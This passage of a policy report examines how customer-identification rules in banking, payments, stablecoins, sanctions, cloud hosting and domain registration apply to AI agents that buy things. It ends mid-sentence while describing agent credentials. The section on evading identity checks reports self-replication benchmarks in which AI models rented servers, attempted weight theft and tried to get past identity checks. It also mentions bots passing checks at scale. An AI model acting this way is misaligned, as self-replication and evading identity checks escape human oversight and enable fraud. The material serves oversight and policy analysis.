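Under its customer identification program, a bank must collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and check enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), which proposes similar duties for stablecoin issuers, shows that an AI agent fits these rules poorly. FinCEN's regulations define a person as an individual, a company or another body with legal personality. An individual who opens an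 account for a group that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, is the customer. By the same logic, whoever opens an account for an agent is the customer.

If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under the US rule, these are everyone with at least 25% of the equity and one individual who runs the company. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its federal register. In February 2026, it stopped requiring banks to check owners again each time a customer opens a new account, as FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) notes. If an operator sold an agent's company after opening its first account, the bank might now take longer to notice.

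A bank monitors transactions by working out what activity to expect from a customer and looking for departures from it. Once the bank accepts an agent's hundreds of small overnight payments as normal, a harmful burst of them will be harder to spot.

A bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal proceeds, evades the Bank Secrecy Act's rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. "Reason to suspect" covers what the bank should have known, so it can't excuse itself by failing to look. The bank must keep the report secret from the customer. It owes the duty to file to the government, and the Act gives victims no right to sue if it fails to do so. Forty misspelled domain names at $10 each cost $400, far below the threshold, though the bank may still report the purchase voluntarily.

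The European Union has similar rules, now mostly in national laws based on EU directives. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It requires reports of suspicious transactions of any amount, including attempted ones, and bars crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts. It allows banks to use AI in decisions about customers, subject to human intervention, but has no specific rules for customers that act through AI agents.

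### A card payment by an agent

Suppose the operator gives the agent a debit card from a US business account, and the agent uses it to buy the forty domains. The registrar accepts cards through a payment processor, which works with an acquiring bank (one that collects card payments for merchants). A separate company may run the software the agent uses to place orders. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, describes Visa's new rules for such companies.

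| Business | Duty connected with the payment | Owed to |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's bank | Identify the operator, monitor the account, report suspicion | FinCEN and the bank's supervisor |
| Agent payment platform | Register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce spending controls, keep records | Visa |
| Registrar | Follow the rules for accepting cards | Processor and acquiring bank |
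| Processor | Check the registrar and watch its sales for fraud | Acquiring bank and card network |
| Acquiring bank | Identify and monitor its own customers, report suspicion | FinCEN and the bank's supervisor |

A payment processor's customer is usually the merchant, such as a registrar that sells to an agent. The processor wants to know whether the registrar is a real business and whether its buyers will demand their money back, and it normally has no relationship with the agent or the operator. The operator's bank knows the operator but not what the agent bought. The registrar knows what the agent bought, but it has no know-your-customer (KYC) duty under the Bank Secrecy Act. There may therefore be no one in the chain who is required to examine what the agent is doing.

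The processor may also fall outside the Act. The Act covers money transmitters, businesses that accept money from one person and pass it to another, but FinCEN's definition excludes some payment processors. To qualify, a processor must handle payments for goods, services or bills, have an agreement with the seller, and use a clearing system open only to institutions that the Act already regulates. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary shopping, since a regulated bank has already identified the cardholder, but less so when a thief has given the agent a stolen card. European law generally covers payment institutions that collect card payments, but their customer is still usually the merchant.

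Other US payment rules determine who loses money when an agent buys the wrong thing. According to Goodwin, a user who gives an agent their credentials generally cannot hold the bank responsible for the resulting payments. In credit card disputes, the merchant usually bears the loss. These rules divide losses among the parties to the sale and their banks, but do not help a bank whose name an agent has imitated, or that bank's customers.

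### Network rules and the Federal Trade Commission

Card networks also police merchants, mainly by counting disputed payments. Goodwin notes that merchants with too many chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) risk penalties or losing their processor. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that acquiring banks have dropped, and acquiring banks check it before accepting a new merchant. Like Stripe's powers over merchants, these controls do little about an agent that only buys, because spending its operator's money causes no chargebacks.

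The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has sued processors that served fraudulent merchants. In 2020 the processor First Data agreed to pay $40.2 million to settle charges that it had handled payments for scams despite repeated warnings. In 2025 Paddle, a British payments company, agreed to pay $5 million over charges that it had given tech-support scammers access to the US card system. An FTC rule on telemarketing fraud prohibits anyone from giving a seller substantial help while knowing about the deception or consciously avoiding that knowledge. The processor's evidence is usually a pattern of complaints and refunds on the merchant's account, which may not exist when the harmful party is the buyer.

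*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is closer to an agent's purchase, because the wrongdoers were the people making the payments. Neovi ran a website where users could create a cheque drawn on a bank account by entering the account number, and fraudsters entered other people's numbers. More than 150,000 cheques, worth over $400 million, came from user accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud. A federal appeals court held Neovi liable for an unfair practice because it had created and delivered cheques without properly verifying that users had authority to draw on the bank accounts. The FTC did not have to prove that Neovi intended any harm.

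The FTC could make a similar argument against a service that let agents spend from accounts without checking that the owners had agreed. The FTC's case would be much weaker if an agent spent its operator's own money on something harmful. Neovi could have protected the people whose accounts the fraudsters charged by checking who controlled those accounts, but such a check would not reveal what a buyer planned to do with a server.

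### A stablecoin payment from a self-hosted wallet

Now suppose that the agent rents a server from a host like Conway and pays through x402 from a self-hosted wallet.

1. The agent's software creates the wallet. No business holds the money, so nobody has a duty to identify the wallet's owner.
2. The operator buys stablecoins on a US exchange and sends them to the wallet. The exchange is a money transmitter. It must have procedures for verifying customers, collect identifying information for transfers over $3,000, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN.
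3. The agent signs a payment to the host. The issuer's smart contract, a program on the blockchain that records who holds the coins, moves the balance. The issuer owes the government compliance with sanctions and court orders, but has no duty to find out who signed.
4. A settlement service may check and submit the payment. If it takes control of the coins and passes them on, it is probably a money transmitter with duties to FinCEN. If it only relays a transfer that the agent has signed, it probably isn't.
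5. The host delivers the server. The Bank Secrecy Act does not require it to identify the buyer.
6. The host sells the coins through an exchange, which must verify the host and may examine where the coins came from.

FinCEN has long said that companies processing cryptocurrency payments can't use the exclusion for card processors, because a public blockchain is open to everyone. A company that took the agent's stablecoins and passed them to the host could therefore have KYC duties that a card processor in the same position would not.

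If the operator funded the wallet from an exchange, investigators can trace the payment back to that exchange and ask for the operator's name. If the agent earned its coins from other self-hosted wallets, they may find only more wallets. EU law has the same gap. Crypto companies must assess whether their customer controls a self-hosted wallet when a transfer to or from it exceeds €1,000, but the rule doesn't cover payments made directly between two such wallets.

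The United States is now writing rules for stablecoin issuers. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. A final rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, takes effect with the Act on 18 January 2027. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), it covers matters such as reserves and redemption but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. Agencies proposed detailed rules on those subjects and on customer identification in April and June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the April rules would take effect 12 months after the agencies finalize them. Until the new rules apply, issuers have the existing duties of money transmitters.

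Even the new rules would not make the agent the issuer's customer. FinCEN proposes that only people with a formal relationship with the issuer, such as those who redeem coins directly, should count as customers, which would exclude someone who pays a vendor from a self-hosted wallet. FinCEN reasons that a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify an identity, and that a wider duty would oblige issuers to identify coin users worldwide, which could "potentially cripple the industry".

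That objection to checking everyone is fair, but it overlooks the secondary market, where people transfer stablecoins without dealing directly with the issuer. These payments most need attention because FinCEN and OFAC assess that most illicit stablecoin activity takes place there. The April proposal contains no separate duty to monitor this market, but it does require issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions there. Many can already do this by barring a wallet address from the smart contract.

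Once somebody had linked an address to a crime, the issuer could therefore stop a harmful agent from spending the coins held there, even without knowing who operated it. The agent could still spend from any other wallets it had. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges in August 2026.

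### Sanctions and software nobody owns

Ignorance is less of a defence under sanctions law. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people, companies and other targets with whom Americans may not deal. The prohibition covers registrars, hosts and API vendors as well as banks. Civil liability is strict, so a company can face a penalty even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that its customer was on the list. Under the main statute, the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

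Automating sales doesn't excuse a seller from sanctions law. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 to settle claims that it had served sanctioned people and places. Among other things, its screening software had missed a Crimean address spelled "Krimea". The size of a penalty still depends partly on what the seller knew, and OFAC treats a good compliance program as a reason for leniency. But most companies have no explicit duty to run one. Mayer Brown notes that the April proposal would be the first rule to impose such a duty on a category of Americans, namely stablecoin issuers.

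Strict liability gives a provider a good reason to identify its customers, but doesn't help it do so. A host that sells to an anonymous wallet can check the wallet's address against OFAC's list, but a new wallet won't be on it. Screening also doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do, so an agent instructed to poison a reservoir would pass if its operator wasn't on a list.

Software that nobody owns raises a further problem, which a US appeals court considered in *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024). Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes deposits from many users so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money is whose. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Six users sued. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, but the court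 held that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, change them or keep others from using them. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The decision binds courts in only three states. Unlike Tornado Cash, most ownerless agents would run on a server that the host can switch off and hold coins that an issuer can often freeze, so a court could easily find that the server and the coins are property. But OFAC would still need to show that a foreign person or country had an interest in them, which could be difficult if it couldn't find the operator.

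Claims that nobody controls a piece of software also deserve some suspicion. In July 2026, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, examined decentralised finance (DeFi), or financial services that run on smart contracts. According to *FATF Flags Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals* (2026), FATF found that some central control often remains despite claims of decentralisation, and that 93% of jurisdictions had not implemented its standards for DeFi. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026) reports that FATF wants governments to bring platforms with such control under the rules. An investigator should likewise first check who pays for a supposedly ownerless agent or can change its instructions.

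### What the authorities have said about agents

Authorities have mostly discussed agents as tools for criminals or banks, and have said little about them as customers. In October 2025, FATF announced *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a study intended to raise awareness that criminals can exploit AI agents and deepfakes (FATF 2025). According to the law firm TLT, one concern in the study is autonomous agents that run laundering schemes without human supervision. 21 Analytics, a compliance software company, reports that FATF's July 2026 update on virtual assets added the risk that agents could help attackers find weaknesses in smart contracts. None of these warnings explains how a bank should identify an agent or its operator.

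FinCEN appears to have issued no guidance on agents as customers. Its April proposal mentions AI as a tool issuers might use to detect crime. US banking regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' own models the same month, but *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called in June for safeguards against AI risks at financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

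The European Banking Authority warned in July 2025 that criminals were using AI to forge documents and automate laundering. Neither it nor the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority seems to have said what a bank should record about a customer's agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, argued on 2 December 2026 that regulation had also not caught up with fraudsters who trick agents into paying them. For now, banks have to apply rules about people and companies to the operator and work out the rest themselves.

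### Does financial KYC reduce crime?

KYC is expensive, and there is surprisingly little evidence on whether it prevents crime. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the findings of an industry and government summit, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also reports that recorded confiscations remain small and that nobody measures the preventive effect. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) compared official estimates of criminal proceeds with the sums authorities recover. Pol concluded that the anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. The estimates of criminal proceeds are very rough, and the calculation misses any crime that KYC deterred, so it is much better evidence that recoveries are low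 than that KYC has no effect.

Suspicious activity reports help investigators. The IRS's criminal investigation arm said in 2025 that, in 87% of the cases it had recommended for prosecution over three years, the main suspect appeared in a Bank Secrecy Act filing. This doesn't show that the filings started those cases, or that the cases would have failed without them.

Most of the alerts that banks review do not lead to an inquiry from law enforcement. In 2017, 19 institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The share of alerts that proved useful may be higher, because investigators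 can use a report without contacting the bank. Banks that want lighter rules also have an interest in showing that the current ones waste effort.

*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports a field experiment on whether firms that set up companies follow identity rules. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in more than 180 countries. They varied the messages at random to see what changed the replies. Nearly half the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Reminding the firms of the international rules made no clear difference. The firms sell companies that an AI agent's operator could hide behind, though they are not banks themselves.

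Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found in *Drug Money and Bank Lending* that a stricter anti-money-laundering system, which Colombia introduced in 2008, moved dirty money out of banks. Deposits in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking fell relative to deposits elsewhere. The banks that lost those deposits then lent less in other places, and small firms that depended on them cut investment and jobs. The study doesn't show whether drug trafficking declined, and the traffickers may just have kept their money somewhere else.

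### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

KYC also leads banks to turn away lawful customers. A US Government Accountability Office survey published in 2018 estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers considered high risk, because such customers attracted closer regulatory scrutiny. In Britain, major banks closed more than 140,000 of about 5.3 million business accounts in a year, or around 2.7%, according to figures a parliamentary committee published in 2024. The closures had various causes, including inactivity. Neither figure shows how many customers were innocent, since banks rarely learn whether someone they refused would have committed a crime.

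US banks now face pressure over closing accounts as well as over keeping them open. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reported investigations into banks that allegedly closed customers' accounts unfairly, and an $80 million penalty against the broker Canaccord Genuity, the largest ever imposed on a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank unsure what an agent is doing could get into trouble for either keeping or dropping the customer. Many banks would probably bar agents from their accounts, which would mostly affect honest operators.

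### What payments can show about an aim

A bank may identify a customer correctly and still not learn what the money is for, as the September 11 attacks show. The hijackers opened US bank accounts in their own names and moved about $300,000 through them. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that no financial institution had filed a suspicious activity report on the hijackers before the attacks. The staff also concluded that, even in hindsight, nothing in the transactions should have prompted one. The payments looked like those of foreign students living in the United States.

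Payment records are much more useful once a crime starts to make money. The operator of the fake bank site has to collect what its victims lose, and banks know well the pattern of many strangers paying into a new account, followed by immediate withdrawals. KYC may catch the fraud when the proceeds arrive, after the first victims have already paid. It would also give investigators a name if the account belonged to the operator rather than to someone paid to lend their identity.

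An agent trying to damage a power grid or spread a disease may never receive any money. It could make only small, lawful purchases with legally obtained money, and its bank might know who the operator is and still see nothing wrong. The Bank Secrecy Act does not cover most of the companies that would see more evidence of the agent's aim, such as its model vendor and the sellers it buys from.

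## Identity checks on customers of hosting and computing services

A hosting company often sees more of what an agent does than the operator's bank does, but in the United States it may sell to almost anyone. Unlike a bank, it usually breaks no identification rule by selling to someone with a day-old email address and a borrowed card. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the industry what hosts collect before they open an account. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reports that commenters described no standard practice, though hosts normally ask for an email address and a means of payment.

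The US government has been trying to change this since 2021, but its rule is still only a proposal. In November 2026 it put a different rule into force that governs who may use very large amounts of computing power. It requires some hosts to ask where a customer is headquartered, but it has almost nothing to do with agents.

### The 2021 order and the rule proposed in 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The term means rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no customer records, so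 a court order to the American host produced no name.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, extended the plan by explicitly covering foreign resellers and requiring reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule to carry out both orders. It presented the rule as similar to the know-your-customer duties that other industries already have.

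The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, would require a provider to collect certain details before opening an account for a foreign customer. These are the customer's full name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the places from which the customer will use the service. A cryptocurrency wallet address counts as payment information. The provider would also log the IP address and time of each later login. If the customer is a company, the provider would need the same details for its beneficial owners, whom the proposal defines much as banking rules do. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

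The provider would then verify the customer's identity using documents, other evidence, or both. It would have to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, the same standard banks use. American customers would be exempt from verification, but the provider would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that they are American. BIS therefore expected providers to collect basic details from every customer.

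Each provider would write its own procedures for customers who fail the check, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted or closely monitored use while checks continue, and when to close the account. Once a year it would tell the department how many foreign accounts remained unverified and how it would stop those customers from signing up again. It would keep identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

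US providers would also be responsible for their foreign resellers, each of which would need its own identification program. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

### What the proposal would mean for an agent

The proposed rule defines a customer as the individual or organisation that contracts with the provider. An agent is neither, so the provider would have to identify the agent's operator, as a bank does. The text discusses at length the AI models that customers might train, but it doesn't address AI agents as buyers.

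If the operator of the agent with forty misspelled bank domains lived abroad, the host would have to verify the operator before renting out the mail server. An operator in Ohio would only have to show that they were American. The registrar would not have to verify the operator, because BIS excluded domain registration on the ground that a registrar supplies no computing resources. The rule would therefore not cover the purchase of the domains, which is the clearest sign of the fraud.

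An ownerless agent would have more difficulty, since it could give a wallet address but not the name of a person behind it. The rule's wording also may not cover servers sold without an account, as on Conway. The rule applies when a provider opens an account, which it defines as a formal business relationship in which transaction details are recorded. A seller that takes a signed payment and hands over a server could argue that it has no such relationship. BIS would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would exempt the sellers who know least about their customers, but the drafters do not seem to have had such sales in mind.

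The reporting duty is narrower than the duty to identify customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which an investigator may infer from wilful blindness. BIS would define the models later, perhaps by how much computing was used to train them. A phishing agent trains no model, so the host would not have to file this report even if the operator had told it about the phishing plan in writing. BIS did ask for comments on whether providers should have to report warning signs of malicious activity more generally.

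The proposal's exemption may be its most useful part for catching harmful agents. A provider could skip the identity checks if the department approved its program for deterring abuse. The program would have to define warning signs, such as unusual account activity or complaints from outsiders, then detect them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying the police. If an agent's aim can be inferred, it is from evidence like this rather than from a passport. But an exempt host might catch the phishing agent and shut it down without knowing whom to report.

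### Where the proposal stands

No final rule had followed by May 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 describes the three most important rules that BIS planned to issue, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The identity rule is not among them, so it is clearly not a priority, but the department has not necessarily withdrawn it.

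The legal basis has also shrunk. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, according to a presidential notice published in the Federal Register in March 2026. The same notice extended for another year the national emergency on which the 2021 order depends, so the department could still require hosts to verify foreign customers. The reports on AI training and most of the detail on foreign resellers came from the revoked order and would probably need a new legal basis.

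For now, a US host can ask its customers for only an email address and a payment without violating the 2021 order or the proposal. The order instructs the department, not hosts, and the proposal is not binding.

### The export rule of November 2026

US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A new BIS rule narrows that position. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

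Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new section 744.24, which requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign-based companies. It covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A licence is also required when a data centre that already has its chips starts providing that much computing power to such companies. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

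"Knowledge" has the same meaning here as in the 2024 proposal, so a host can't protect itself by deliberately not asking who owns a customer that rents thousands of chips.

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), whether at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. The unit comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under the strictest controls.

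A cheap rented server might have two ordinary processor cores, each running at 3 billion cycles per second and doing 32 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers.

- The two cores together do 2 × 3 billion × 32 = 192 billion operations per second, or 0.192 trillion.
- Multiplied by 32 bits, that gives a TPP of about 6.
- The threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 6, or about two million times higher.

| What the customer rents | Approximate TPP | Number needed to reach the threshold |
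|---|---|---|
| Server with two ordinary cores | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| One chip at the 4,800 level | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip | 15,800 | 760 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 95 |

An agent that calls a language model through an API needs only the first of these, because the API vendor supplies the chips that run the model. An agent that hosts its own copy of a large model might need the last, which is only about 1% of the threshold. The comparison overstates the rule's reach, because the licence requirement covers advanced chips and the cheap server has none.

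The threshold may count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so that even a small customer adds to a total that needs a licence. But the host would then be checking who owns the customer and how much it rents, and would have no reason to look at what the customer's agent was doing. It would have no reason to check at all if the operator was a company in Texas, and an agent without an owner has no headquarters to check.

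This is not really a fault in the rule, because the rule has a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. The rule is the only one of these US measures in force, but it is not a general KYC duty for cloud providers.

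### Checking only the largest customers

The idea of applying KYC above a threshold of computing power is older than the export rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require providers of large-scale computing to verify customers who rent enough to train a frontier model, to keep records, and to report high-risk customers.

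Egan and Heim argue that training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing, which a developer must own or rent. A company has little control over a chip once it has sold it, but a cloud provider can measure how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Control over rented computing can therefore be more precise than control over chip sales, and it would give the government early warning of who was building what. A high threshold would exempt ordinary customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to adjust the threshold as technology changed and to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, since customers could otherwise rent elsewhere.

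A customer might also split a training run among several providers to stay below the threshold at each. A more basic objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers keep getting more capability from less computing.

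The threshold is far too high to catch harmful purchases by agents. Egan and Heim were concerned with who makes a dangerous model, and acknowledged that their scheme would not address every risk from AI. Someone who only uses a model to defraud pensioners needs very little computing. A threshold low enough to include that person's server would include almost every other customer, and the scheme would lose its main advantage, which is that it affects very few customers.

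### Domain names in the European Union

European law sets an identity rule for domain names, one of the cheapest things an agent buys. Under Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, member states must require registrars, and the registries that run domain endings such as .de, to keep accurate and complete data on each domain's holder, including a name, email address and telephone number. Registrars and registries must also publish their procedures for verifying the data and answer lawful, justified requests for it within 72 hours. A bank that found a copy of its login page could use this rule to ask who had registered the domain.

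The directive leaves the meaning of verification largely to national law and industry practice. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, says that registrars should verify at least one means of contacting the domain holder. This would add little for registrars of .com and many other endings, which already have to verify an email address or telephone number under their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. An agent with its own mailbox could pass such a check, because it confirms only that somebody or something answers. The name given with the address could still be invented.

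Some domain registries have stricter identity checks. Denmark's introduced them in 2017 and later reported that the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeits had fallen steeply. Some of those sellers probably moved to other top-level domains, so counterfeiting as a whole may have fallen much less. But this is fairly good evidence that a real identity check can keep abusers away from a particular provider.

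Member states had to put NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for not having fully done so. Cloud and hosting companies also have security duties under the directive, but Article 28 doesn't require them to verify who rents a server. The American proposal would require an identity check for renting the mail server but not for registering the forty domains.

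### Whether an agent can get past a check

Identity checks would do more against ownerless agents if agents could not pass them alone. In April 2025, that seemed roughly true. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, measured whether models had the abilities they would need to copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help, such as getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and setting up copies that last. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families.

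RepliBench tested five AI models on 20 families of tasks that involve abilities needed for self-replication. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. RepliBench concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the abilities it requires were improving quickly.

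AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported a success rate of over 60% for two leading models on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models in 2023. The tests were simplified, and AISI still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. The overall score also doesn't show how much of the improvement was on identity checks. But the models tested are now a year old, so the score is better read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

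Criminals' bots have since passed identity checks outside the laboratory, in the bulk sign-ups that Anthropic reported in September 2026. People built and ran those bots, so the case doesn't show that an agent could do the same unaided. The difference matters less to a host, because in either case it has verified a customer who doesn't exist.

Many agents never face the problem that RepliBench tested. An agent that uses its operator's account relies on a check the operator has already passed, and one that buys from a seller like Conway faces no check. RepliBench's result is therefore reassuring only about agents that have neither a cooperative human nor a lax seller. As long as some hosts don't check identity, failing a check elsewhere does little to stop an agent.

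### Privacy and cost against security

The hosting industry strongly opposed the 2024 proposal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosts, cloud companies and domain businesses, argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. That seems right, since anyone can claim to be American, and a provider facing large fines for a mistake would be unwise to accept the claim without evidence. The coalition also objected that the definition of infrastructure was so loose it might cover blogging platforms and online storage, and said the rule would in effect require people to "get a license to use the Internet".

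BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, according to the coalition. The coalition countered with a 2022 survey of banks, in which a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Those bank figures are a poor guide to checking customers who rent servers. A review that takes months probably involves a large company with complicated ownership, and Fenergo, which carried out the survey, sells software that banks use for these reviews. But even $39 is a lot for a small host. A customer who pays $5 a month would have to stay for nearly eight months before the revenue covered the check, without counting the cost of running the server.

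The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise called KYC costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. Both groups relied on a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that verifying foreign customers as the 2021 order proposed "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might cause friction with allies. The committee's members are mostly telecommunications and technology executives, so it is not entirely independent of the companies that would have to pay for the checks. But BIS's own summary of the 2021 comments includes the same objection, that skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. The coalition also pointed out that three years after the order, nobody had reliable data on which hosting products attackers used or how much harm an identity rule would prevent.

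India has had a broad rule since 2022. Data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) must record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact details and keep them for at least five years. They must also record why each customer is hiring the service, which is unusually close to asking about harmful aims, though a fraudster will presumably not admit to one. Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India in protest, but their customers could still use the companies' servers abroad. India therefore lost some business, and the authorities did not get the records they wanted from those companies.

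Identity checks would mainly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. A journalist in an authoritarian country, for example, may need a server that isn't tied to a passport. Every host that stores identity documents is also a target for thieves, and a small host is likely to protect the documents less well than a bank would. The 2024 proposal would have limited who could see the records and required safeguards such as encryption, though not collecting the documents at all is the simplest way to prevent a leak.

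Identity checks help mostly after the harm is done, when investigators have someone to question and victims have someone to sue. They also make bans harder to evade. The operators who copied Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts would have had to work harder if each account had needed a separate verified person. But checks would hardly hinder an operator who needs only one account and is willing to use a stolen identity for it.

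Checking every customer's identity at signup therefore seems to do more harm than good for the smallest purchases. A host could let anyone rent a small server and ask for proof of identity only when the customer wanted to send bulk email, rent many machines at once, or keep using the service after a credible complaint. This would spare the journalist with a small website from the check, and it would have stopped the fake bank's mail server before its first large mailing. It would do little to stop an agent that could do its harm from one server without sending bulk email or drawing complaints.

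## Credentials that identify the agent and the person behind it

A host that checks identity at sign-up learns who opened the account, but not whether the software now using it belongs to that person or whether they asked it to buy anything. Schemes that the industry calls "know your agent" try to provide this missing information by attaching a credential, a piece of data that a seller can verify, to the agent's requests.

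A seller may want to know four things about an agent: which software it is, who operates it, what the operator authorized it to do, and how it has behaved before. Most know-your-agent products cover only one or two of these. For example, a shop that has confirmed that a request came from OpenAI's servers still doesn't know which of OpenAI's users sent it.

### Which software sent the request

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address and the name the program gives. Any program can give a false name, and unrelated customers of a cloud company may share an address. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, uses digital signatures instead. The company that runs the agent keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature was made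 with the private key.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a guide from a fraud-detection company, reproduces a signed request from OpenAI's browsing agent. The exchange works like this:

1. OpenAI's system signs the site's address, the page, and the method (whether the agent is fetching or submitting something). It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a nonce, a value meant for a single use.
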